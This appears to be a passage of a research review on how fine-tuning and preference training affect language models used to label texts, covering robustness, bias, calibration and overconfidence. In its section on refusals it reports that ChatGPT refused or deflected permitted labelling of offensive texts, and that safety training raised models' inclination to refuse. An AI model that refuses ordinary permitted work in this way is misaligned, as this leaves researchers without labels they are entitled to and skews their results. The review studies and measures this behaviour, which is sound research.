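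Earlier models had much the same weakness. One SQuAD test adds a misleading sentence to the passage. With three examples in the prompt, this lowered F1 by 20 points for text-davinci-001, 21 for text-davinci-002 and 22 for text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO. BERT, an older and far smaller model trained specifically on SQuAD, lost 55 points. The large models were more robust than BERT, but PPO had not improved their robustness.

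On the laptop reviews, the result again depends on the prompt. When an edit reversed the sentiment towards the feature in question and the prompt contained no examples, text-davinci-002 scored 57% and text-davinci-003 scored 47%, so PPO seems to have made the model more fragile. With three examples in the prompt, the scores were 57% and 59%.

### SFT and preference training in the same open model

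OpenAI never published the details of its models' training, so a cleaner test would compare two copies of an open model, one saved after SFT and the other after preference training, on the same labelling prompts. Several published comparisons come close to this design.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used SFT to train OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations. In each round of the preference stage, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling, much like InstructGPT's alignment tax. Scores on common-sense questions, most of them multiple-choice, rose and then fell.

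None of these tests involved labelling texts, but answering multiple-choice questions is fairly similar. A little preference training improved results on those questions, but more of it made them worse. The reading tests were scored with F1, which penalises extra words, so longer answers may explain part of the decline on those tests. Lin and colleagues also found that, for the same reward, averaging the parameters of the models from before and after the preference stage preserved more of the old abilities than a stronger KL penalty did.

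*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) gives scores for a model with 1.5 billion parameters after SFT and again after preference training with DPO. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 40.7 to 56.2. Its accuracy barely changed on a Russian version of the MultiNLI task (48.4 to 47.8) and on Russian reading questions with four options (64.0 to 63.1). This is the most direct evidence on the question, although it concerns one small model and DPO instead of PPO.

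Average accuracy can stay the same while many labels change. If two models guess at random between "yes" and "no", both score about 50%, but only the first is right on about a quarter of the items and only the second is right on another quarter. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared answers item by item and subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. They covered nearly 30 combinations of model and training, and gave base models a few examples only to teach them the answer format. Post-training caused low to moderate losses overall, the worst on questions about culture and factual knowledge, and large gains in mathematics when reasoning training started from a base model. For reasoning training, they grouped SFT and reinforcement learning together because the two had similar effects. They note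 that a lost answer may still be in the model but be harder to get out.

Preference training on the labelling task itself has added little to SFT. *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024) tested two models on picking out passages about patients with urinary tract infections. SFT raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.98 for Llama 3 and from 0.73 to 0.97 for Mistral. DPO after that did not change the scores significantly (0.95 and 0.97). In *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5 after SFT and 68.4 with DPO.

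We should expect this with two labels, because an example answer of "yes" already implies that "yes" is better than "no", so recording that preference adds no information. Preferences are more useful when many answers are acceptable and some are better than others. *ClaHF* (2026), which tries to adapt RLHF to classification, notes that no mature method exists. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) reports that small models trained on a task's own labels do better than large chat models given only an instruction.

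Researchers could run the missing experiment with public models. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1, released copies from the end of SFT, of DPO and of a last stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used these copies as starting points for reward models, which pick the better of two answers. On pairs that tested reasoning, reward models built from the SFT copy did about 8.5% better than those built from the base model, while those built from the DPO copy did only 1.3% better. The reward models were trained further, so we can't tell from these results how well each copy would label a text from a prompt.

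### When accurate labels give wrong conclusions

Social scientists usually want labels to test a claim, such as that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) checked whether labels from language models lead to the same conclusions as human labels. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science, including those of Gilardi and colleagues, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

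Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and the smallest in about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels. This measure gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and hypotheses where they don't. For GPT-4o, the best model in the test, the errors break down as follows:

- Where the human labels showed no significant difference, the model's labels produced one 26% of the time.
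- Where they did show a difference, the model's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time.

A model with high accuracy can still lead to wrong conclusions if its errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose 1,000 tweets mention Trump and 1,000 don't, and 30% of each group present content moderation as a problem. A model that wrongly adds the label "problem" to 100 of the Trump tweets, and makes no other mistakes, is 95% accurate. But its labels put the share at 40% in the Trump group and 30% in the other, a highly statistically significant difference even though the true shares are equal. ChatGPT was 83% accurate on the Congress tweets in 2023. On the same tweets, Baumann and colleagues report a case with an F1 of 96% in which 16% of the conclusions were still wrong. For several models and tasks, the labels led to wrong conclusions more often than labels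 with the same F1 and randomly placed errors would have.

Researchers may also be able to get the answer they want through their choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. The figure was 70% when the choice was limited to the seven best models. On average, more detailed prompts and added examples did little to reduce the risk. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompts in advance and report every combination they try.

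All 18 models were instruction-tuned versions, so we can't learn from the results whether human feedback makes wrong conclusions more or less likely. The newest were Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both from 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Larger models generally did better, so today's error rates are probably lower, but progress was slowing among the models tested. For Llama models, the risk of a wrong conclusion fell from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 37% at 8 billion, but only to 32% at 70 billion. Qwen3 32B did slightly worse than the older Qwen2.5 32B.

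Human labels remain useful even in small numbers. Using 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they filled in the rest of the dataset with uncorrected model labels. However, tests on such a small sample miss many real differences. Statistical corrections that combine the two kinds of label also reduce false findings, but they raised the share of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 85 papers that recommend language models for labelling, and 48 of them did not discuss checking the model's labels.

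## Which labels aligned models lean towards

Two models with the same accuracy can lean towards opposite labels. Suppose a moderator has 1,000 posts, of which 200 are abusive, and tries two models on them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts labelled abusive | 190 | 110 |
| Abusive posts missed | 10 | 90 |
| Harmless posts labelled abusive | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless posts labelled harmless | 710 | 790 |

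Each model makes 100 mistakes, so both are 90% accurate. But model A labels 280 posts abusive and model B only 120. Model A's false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags, is 90/800, or 11%, and model B's is 1%. Model A's false-negative rate, the share of abusive posts it misses, is 5%, and model B's is 45%.

Many studies report precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the model flags (95% for A, 55% for B), and precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive (68% for A, 92% for B). Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of flagged posts to abusive posts, which is 280/200 = 1.4 for model A. So if recall is higher than precision, the model uses the label more often than the annotators did.

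### ChatGPT's negative labels

In *ChatGPT*, Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) tested the model on 25 language tasks soon after its release, using more than 38,000 prompts. They compared it with the best specialised model they could run or find for each task. ChatGPT scored lower on all 25, averaging 56.5 against 73.7. They measured each shortfall as a percentage of the specialised model's score, so a score of 60 against 80 is a loss of 25%. The loss averaged 25.5% across all tasks, 52.6% on eight tasks related to emotion and 12.8% on the other 17.

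The figure for emotion depends heavily on one dataset. Five of the eight tasks use GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 possible labels. In one of those five, ChatGPT had to guess a particular annotator's choices without knowing anything about that person. The average loss on the other three tasks was 36%, still far above 12.8%. GPT-4 did slightly worse than ChatGPT on the two emotion tasks where the team tried it.

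Kocoń and colleagues also found that ChatGPT tended to label texts more negatively than people did. Their clearest evidence comes from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, but they report two counts the wrong way round. They write that ChatGPT labelled 11 texts aggressive that people had labelled non-aggressive, and labelled 207 texts non-aggressive that people had labelled aggressive. Their statistics imply that only about 130 of the 987 texts were aggressive, so ChatGPT cannot have missed 207. Swapping the two counts makes them consistent with the accuracy and F1 that the paper reports. With the counts swapped, ChatGPT missed about 8% of the aggressive texts and flagged about 24% of the others as aggressive, which is the same kind of error that model A makes.

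The evidence from tweets is weaker. ChatGPT labelled 83 positive tweets negative and 27 negative tweets positive, but these 110 cases make up only about 6% of its errors on that task. The other errors all involved the label "neutral".

Human labels can be wrong too, so the team had a psychologist and a linguist review 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of four datasets. The reviewers could accept both labels, one or neither. The table gives the percentage of labels they accepted.

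| Dataset | Human label | ChatGPT's label |
|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy comments (hostile, dismissive, sarcastic and so on) | 43 | 81 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61 | 73 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69 | 55 |
| Aggression on Wikipedia | 68 | 51 |

By the reviewers' standard, ChatGPT's greater sensitivity to unhealthy comments was mostly an improvement. In nearly all the disputes over aggression, ChatGPT had flagged a text that people had not. The reviewers accepted about half of ChatGPT's disputed aggression labels, so roughly half of the apparent over-flagging was defensible. Two reviewers working without detailed guidelines provide limited evidence, but their verdicts are a reason not to treat every departure from the human labels as bias.

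In their abstract, Kocoń and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's bias "most likely" to rules that OpenAI gave its human trainers. This is a conjecture, because they did not test a base model or a model with SFT alone, and they had no access to OpenAI's rules. Their results suggest that the prompt matters a great deal. On Polish consumer reviews, ChatGPT scored 44.1 with the original prompt and between 38.6 and 58.9 with three others, although the team had also changed how it connected to ChatGPT between these tests.

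### Refusals

ChatGPT sometimes gave no label. When Kocoń and colleagues asked whether a racist joke was funny, it replied that the text was offensive and inappropriate in any context. It responded to a furious hostel review with a warning about OpenAI's content policy. For the comment "Wouldn't wipe my arse with it", ChatGPT wrote that it was hard to determine an emotion because the text could seem offensive and vulgar, then added "neutral", which the team recorded as its answer.

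Suppose 300 of 1,000 reviews are negative. A model refuses to label 60 of the negative reviews because they contain insults, and labels everything else correctly. If the researcher leaves out the refusals, accuracy is 100%, but the share of negative reviews falls from 30% to 25.5% (240 of 940). If the software records each refusal as "neutral", the share falls to 24%. Neither result shows that the refused reviews are the angriest. If one group of customers swears more than another, refusals can also create a difference between the groups or hide a real one.

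Kocoń and colleagues left unusable answers out of their scores, but only 13 of the 1,000 aggression prompts produced one, too few to explain the 207 extra flags. Comparing only the probabilities of the permitted labels avoids unusable answers. Otherwise, it is safest to count refusals as a separate outcome and report the number in each group.

Refusals are the part of this behaviour most clearly linked to post-training, because OpenAI attributed some of ChatGPT's refusals to training for caution. However, a model can also learn to refuse by imitating example answers in SFT.

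### Too much hate, or too little

Hate speech has received more attention than other labels. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) studied implicit hate speech, which contains no openly hateful words. It tested Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, the open model Mixtral and GPT-3.5-Turbo on three datasets. Each prompt included six worked examples, balanced between hateful and harmless texts.

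On two of the datasets, Latent Hatred and SBIC, Llama 2 and Mixtral usually had much higher recall than precision, so they called too many texts hateful. Mixtral's gap on Latent Hatred ranged from 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the form of the prompt. Llama 2's gap was largest (12 to 33 points) when it had to fill a blank with "hateful" or "neutral", and fairly small when it also had to explain its answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was trained with RLHF, leaned slightly towards calling too few texts hateful, so RLHF does not always make a model over-flag.

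The lean was much weaker on the third dataset, ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its harmless texts rarely mention a sensitive group and a sensitive topic together. The other two datasets include sentences such as a news headline about vandals targeting the home of black women, which reports hostility without expressing any. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the group or topic within a sentence. They also did not compare the chat models with their base models.

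A base model can have the same weakness before any human feedback, as GPT-J did in Fei and colleagues' test. Classifiers that are not chat models have it too. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Google's toxicity detector Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 others. An example of the kind of text that detectors wrongly flagged begins "Gay people are awesome".

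Systems differ in how hateful they rate the same sentences, which suggests that alignment does not push all models towards the label "hate". In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same 958,500 hateful sentences, built by combining 125 groups with stock phrases. They converted each system's ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, 0.80 for the chat model Mistral Large, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Perspective. GPT-4o's average was therefore closer to Perspective's than to Mistral Large's. For sentences attacking "woke people", the systems' averages ranged from 0.42 to 0.94.

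These scores are not error rates, because a cautious score for a hateful sentence may still lead to the right label. The systems also differ on harmless sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where the two researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Whether that is a false positive depends on the moderator's rules. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) also describes both over- and under-moderation in commercial services.

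### The same sentence about different groups

Errors can differ between groups because the sentences about them differ. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed this problem by changing only the group. They used HateCheck, a set of short English test sentences with 421 templates that are identical for seven groups. In September 2026 they gave the sentences to four current models from Chinese companies. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts.

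For each template, Wang and Song took a model's error for one group (1 if wrong, 0 if right) and subtracted its average error for the other six. For example, if a model misses a hateful sentence about women and the same sentence about one other group, its excess error for women is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The table gives the average excess in percentage points. A positive number means the model made more errors on sentences about that group than on the same sentences about the other groups.

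| Model | Women: hate missed | Women: wrongly flagged | Immigrants: hate missed | Immigrants: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | +8.3 | −0.3 | +2.9 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | +4.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.6 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +0.6 | +1.4 | −0.2 | +2.6 |

The clearest lean is towards missing hatred of women, the opposite of oversensitivity. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Its explanations showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women but caught others. A model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the label, but the labels differ between sentences that are identical except for the group named.

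The result was different for false positives. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, eight of the 13 mistakes for Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences across groups, the gap fell to 3.6 percentage points. That figure is based on only a few texts, and its margin of error runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points.

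MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 counter-speech texts, which quote a hateful remark to object to it. The rate was similar for all groups. A moderator who relied on MiniMax would remove some posts that argue against abuse.

About three quarters of the shared templates are hateful, whereas hate is rare on most sites. Suppose 1% of 10,000 posts are hateful, and a model finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It flags 95 hateful posts and 297 harmless ones, so most of its flags are wrong despite its high accuracy. Researchers need representative samples of posts to measure how many flags are wrong in practice, and *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used such samples to test GPT-5.1's precision and recall.

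### Different definitions

Some of these leanings come from a different definition of the label. Wang and Song found 26 texts that all four models got wrong, nearly ten times as many as expected if the models' errors were independent. Of these, 24 attacked an individual or a group without legal protection, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck counts only attacks on protected groups as hate speech, but the models applied the label to abuse in general. A moderator who wants to remove all abuse would want these texts flagged too.

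Missing instructions can explain some errors, but they do not explain the gap for women. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. Hy4's excess of missed hatred of women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition had a clear effect on the results for immigrants, whom it does not mention. Hy4's excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and the reason it gave for some of the new misses was that immigrants were not on the list.

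Models can also disagree on the same task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Qwen models label answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Any two models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the answers, even when both came from the same company. The dataset came with no detailed guidelines, so each model used its own threshold for what counted as unsafe.

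Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons for such conflicts. An annotator may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's question instead of the answer. The rules may be vague, or annotators may have different values. Better instructions help with the first two. A conflict between models does not show which of the three caused it, or that safety training made either model too strict.

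### Experiments that change the training

*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) measured racial bias in the same models before and after preference training. Earlier research had found that hidden bias against speakers of African American English was strongest in finished models trained with RLHF, but those models differed from the rest in many other ways.

The team measured hidden, or covert, bias by giving a model a tweet in African American English and a version with the same meaning in Standard American English. After each, the model had to complete a sentence about the writer, such as "He is". For every trait, the score is the average of

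ln[ P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | Standard American English) ]

If "calm" has a probability of 0.001 after the first version and 0.002 after the second, the score is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If dialect had no effect on a model's predictions, every trait would score zero. To measure overt bias, the team named the person's race in the prompt instead.

In one study, researchers trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers using DPO, a similar method called ORPO, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. The base model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. This pattern remained after all three kinds of training, although overt bias was easier to change. Longer training, other preference datasets and a different base model,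 Mistral, did not change the overall result.

Running SFT before DPO made the associations harder to change. When the prompt named race, trait scores fell by an average of 0.37 if DPO was applied directly to the base model, but by only 0.03 if SFT came first. So the order of training can matter as much as the choice of preference method.

Barnhart and colleagues conclude that the covert bias comes from pretraining and that current preference training does little to remove it. Their evidence supports this for the models they trained. It is less informative about labels, because they measured which traits a model associates with a speaker, not whether it labels a post abusive. The preference data also wasn't designed to reduce dialect bias, so a more targeted dataset might work better.

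Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, found that safety training changed a model's logits, the raw scores that software converts into probabilities. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained for helpfulness with SFT and DPO, then used DPO again to make it safer. They compared its logits on 500 prompts of random tokens before and after this last step.

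After safety training, the logits of negative words such as "Unfortunately" and "None" at the start of an answer rose much more than those of other tokens. The prompts were random and gave the model nothing to refuse, so it had become more inclined to open negatively whatever the user wrote. A weaker KL penalty made the shift larger. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples whose answers began with negative words did not prevent a similar shift.

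Their remedy, which resembles Zhao and colleagues' "N/A" correction, is to average the shift over random prompts and subtract it from the logits as the model generates text. This made the model refuse fewer harmless requests without making it less safe, so at least part of the shift was unnecessary.

Of these experiments, the one by Tran and colleagues comes closest to isolating an effect of safety training on a one-word label, because it measured how answers open and the label is usually the first word. If one of two equally likely labels gained one logit over the other, its probability would rise from 50% to 73%. But the experiment did not test classification, and a general lean towards negative words would not always favour the label "abusive". A lean towards "no" would make the model miss abuse if a moderator asked "Is this post abusive?", but flag harmless posts if the question were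 "Is this post acceptable?" Asking both questions about the same posts would help a moderator distinguish a lean towards one word from a strict standard for abuse.

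## How confident aligned models are in their labels

A moderator who has no time to read every post can let a model label them all and ask people to check only the labels to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the labels to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 80% are correct.

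The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the labels into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × | confidence_g − accuracy_g |

Here n_g is the number of labels in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model labels 200 posts, 100 of them with 95% confidence and 100 with 65%. If 80 of the first hundred and 60 of the second are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, and the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

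A model can have a calibration error of zero and still not help a moderator decide which labels to check. This would happen if it gave every label 70% confidence and got 70% of them right. If a model is practically certain of every label, its calibration error is about equal to its share of wrong labels, so making it more accurate lowers its calibration error even if its confidence stays the same.

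### InstructGPT, Anthropic's models and GPT-4

Ouyang and colleagues noticed a change in certainty while testing InstructGPT for bias. They used 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in a detail, such as whether a hard worker is named Carl or Jerome, and compared the probabilities a model gave to the two versions. They measured certainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when both sentences are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain of one. A split of 92% to 8% has an entropy of 0.40, and a split of 96% to 4% has 0.24. The table gives the averages for the 175-billion-parameter models.

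| Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT model | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Instruction to be polite and unbiased | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Ouyang and colleagues thought that the instructed models were more certain of their choices, regardless of whether they favoured the stereotype. The SFT model was the most certain in both rows, so the effect did not require reinforcement learning. Without an instruction, the version with pretraining text was no more certain than GPT-3. The test doesn't measure calibration, because neither sentence in a pair is a correct answer.

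Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured calibration in Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest base models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely, made calibration much worse. A labelling scheme with an "other" category may have the same problem.

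Kadavath and colleagues then ran what they call a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but a simple correction, described below, largely fixed it on three tests. They compared this model only with base models, so the result reflects all the training after pretraining.

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, before and after post-training. The calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI published no plot for a version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, so the tenfold increase cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites GPT-4 as evidence that tuning harms calibration even when accuracy improves, and argues that developers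 let this happen because they generally don't measure calibration.

### Measurements on newer models

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) report the most relevant recent experiment for labelling in *Know When You're Wrong*. They measured the model's confidence in a label as that label's share of the probability on all permitted labels, as in the film-review example. They trained three copies of the chat version of Qwen3 4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, on identical data, one each with SFT, DPO and GRPO (the later variant of PPO). The AG News task is to identify the topic of a news story, and the BoolQ task is to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage.

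| Version | AG News, % right | AG News, calibration error | BoolQ, % right | BoolQ, calibration error | Average error, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85.6 | 0.132 | 84.4 | 0.149 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 90.4 | 0.022 | 89.3 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 88.8 | 0.108 | 87.7 | 0.120 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 89.5 | 0.101 | 89.2 | 0.105 | 0.117 |

If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error. For AG News, this gives about 99% for the starting model and nearly 100% after GRPO or DPO. As Xie and colleagues point out, both methods lowered the calibration error only by raising accuracy. They go a little too far in their abstract when they say that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, since its calibration error fell. In this experiment, GRPO and DPO left existing overconfidence in place and SFT removed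 it. But this SFT used correct labels from the same seven tasks, which are very different from the example answers that raters wrote for InstructGPT.

Not all the other models they tested were as overconfident. GLM-4 9B had a calibration error between 0.016 and 0.037 on three of the four tasks with fixed options.

I would expect a further round of PPO to make matters worse, and one result seems to confirm it.

 

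*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) compared Qwen 2.5 7B with and without an extra PPO step on school mathematics problems. The calibration error was 0.43 without the step and 0.51 with it, but accuracy also fell from 54% to 47%, which accounts for most of the increase in error.

Studies comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model have conflicting results. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error than their base versions, at every size and with three ways of measuring confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3 on factual questions, as did Sorensen and colleagues on tasks where people's answers vary. Differences in tasks and prompts may explain the conflict,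 since a base model's calibration depends heavily on the format of the question.

### Which training step raises confidence

Next-token training rewards calibration. Suppose a model gives one of two labels a probability of 70% in cases where that label is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, plausibly but without proof, that pretraining finds such easy improvements.

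A reward for correct labels instead favours certainty, even when the likelier label is wrong four times in ten. In the same cases, a model that chooses the likelier label 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.52, and one that always chooses it earns 0.60. With rewards from human preferences, a low β similarly exaggerates a narrow majority in the model's labels.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on open questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. For Mistral 7B, they also compared the base model with a version after SFT and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is good evidence that the preference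 step harms calibration, although the comparison tested DPO, not PPO.

SFT did worse in an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who followed Tülu 3 from its base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checked answers. They counted wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%, and the count rose at every step, including SFT. Near-certain correct answers also became more common, but the share of near-certain answers that were wrong still rose each time. The sizes of these effects are doubtful because the paper's tables conflict. Tuning lowers Mistral 7B's accuracy in one table and raises it in another.

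These results on SFT are compatible. Imitation calibrates a model for texts like its training examples, which is why SFT on news topics worked well for Xie and colleagues. But it can make a model overconfident when raters' answers draw on knowledge the model lacks, a problem OpenAI acknowledged with ChatGPT.

The chat format also affects confidence. When Huang and colleagues gave tuned models the same bare prompts as base models, roughly half or more of the near-certain errors disappeared, but they attribute most of the problem to the changed parameters. Tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

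Reward models add another bias. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favoured answers with a high stated confidence whether or not the answers were good. They isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing SFT models with the same models after PPO, and found that PPO inflated stated confidence further. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one open reward model preferred plain statements, which scored 4.0 on average, to statements with words of certainty (0.8) or doubt (−1.9). A model can learn to stop writing "probably" without changing the probabilities of its labels, so overconfidence in wording and overconfidence in label probabilities need separate tests.

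### Correcting the confidence

Defenders of RLHF can reply that overconfidence is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues corrected it with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of each label's probability by a number T and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to one. With two labels, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. A label with a probability of 95% has odds of 19 to 1. At T = 2 the odds become √19, or 4.36 to 1, and the probability falls to 4.36/5.36 = 81%. The same correction turns 65% into 58%. In the example of 200 posts, where the accuracies were 80% and 60%, the calibration error falls from 0.10 to about 0.02.

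Kadavath and colleagues used T = 2.5 for all three tests, and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no single temperature could fix. Temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong label, because it never changes which label is most probable. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found that temperature scaling worked well for older classifiers on texts similar to their training data, and that training the classifier with deliberately less certain labels was useful for unfamiliar texts. For chat models trained with RLHF, *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) replaces the single temperature with one that adapts to the input.

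Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested this in 2023 on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. They found that the stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. They tested question answering, not labelling, and only used models that had finished training.

Developers can also reward calibration directly. In RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.20 when it states 100% and 0.36 when it states 60%. *CALIBER* (2026) extends this idea to confidence stated both before and after reasoning. The estimates made before reasoning proved hard to train and could collapse to a handful of values. Leng and colleagues instead changed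 the reward model or the reward calculation, which reduced calibration error with little loss of performance. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to produce overconfidence, but a moderator who uses a finished model has to find out whether its developer used any of these methods.

### When the first token and the written answer differ

Many studies read a label from the probabilities of the first token, which suits a base model whose prompt ends in "Answer:". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that chat models often begin with "Sure" or "Certainly" instead. Suppose a chat model is about to write "This post is not abusive." The first token is "This", and "yes" and "no" might have probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001. Rescaling these two probabilities to sum to 1 gives "yes" 67%, although the written answer is no.

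In *"My Answer is C"* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues compared the two readings on multiple-choice questions and found that the readings differed in over 60% of cases for some models. Telling the models to begin with the option's letter did not remove the mismatch. Part of the apparent miscalibration of chat models may therefore come from reading the probabilities in the wrong place.

Reading the label probabilities where the label appears in the written answer creates a different problem. Once a model has written "This post is clearly", or a page of reasoning, the label is nearly settled, and its probability may be close to 100% however uncertain the model was at first. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that SFT and reinforcement learning make confidence reliable at different stages of reasoning, and that the model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before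 it began reasoning. Sampling several complete answers and counting the labels avoids both problems but takes more compute.

### Sending uncertain labels to people

If the moderator sends every label below 90% confidence to human review, people check the 100 labels at 65% in the example of 200 posts and find 40 mistakes. The moderator expects five mistakes among the 100 unchecked labels at 95%, but there are 20. Temperature scaling would raise the expected number to about 19. But when there are only two possible labels, it never changes how the posts rank by confidence, so a moderator with time to check 100 posts would check the same ones and miss the same 20 mistakes.

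A model's confidence helps catch mistakes if wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On AG News, Xie and colleagues report 0.75 for the starting model, 0.84 after SFT, 0.70 after GRPO and 0.75 after DPO. GRPO made the topic labels more accurate but made the remaining mistakes harder to find using confidence.

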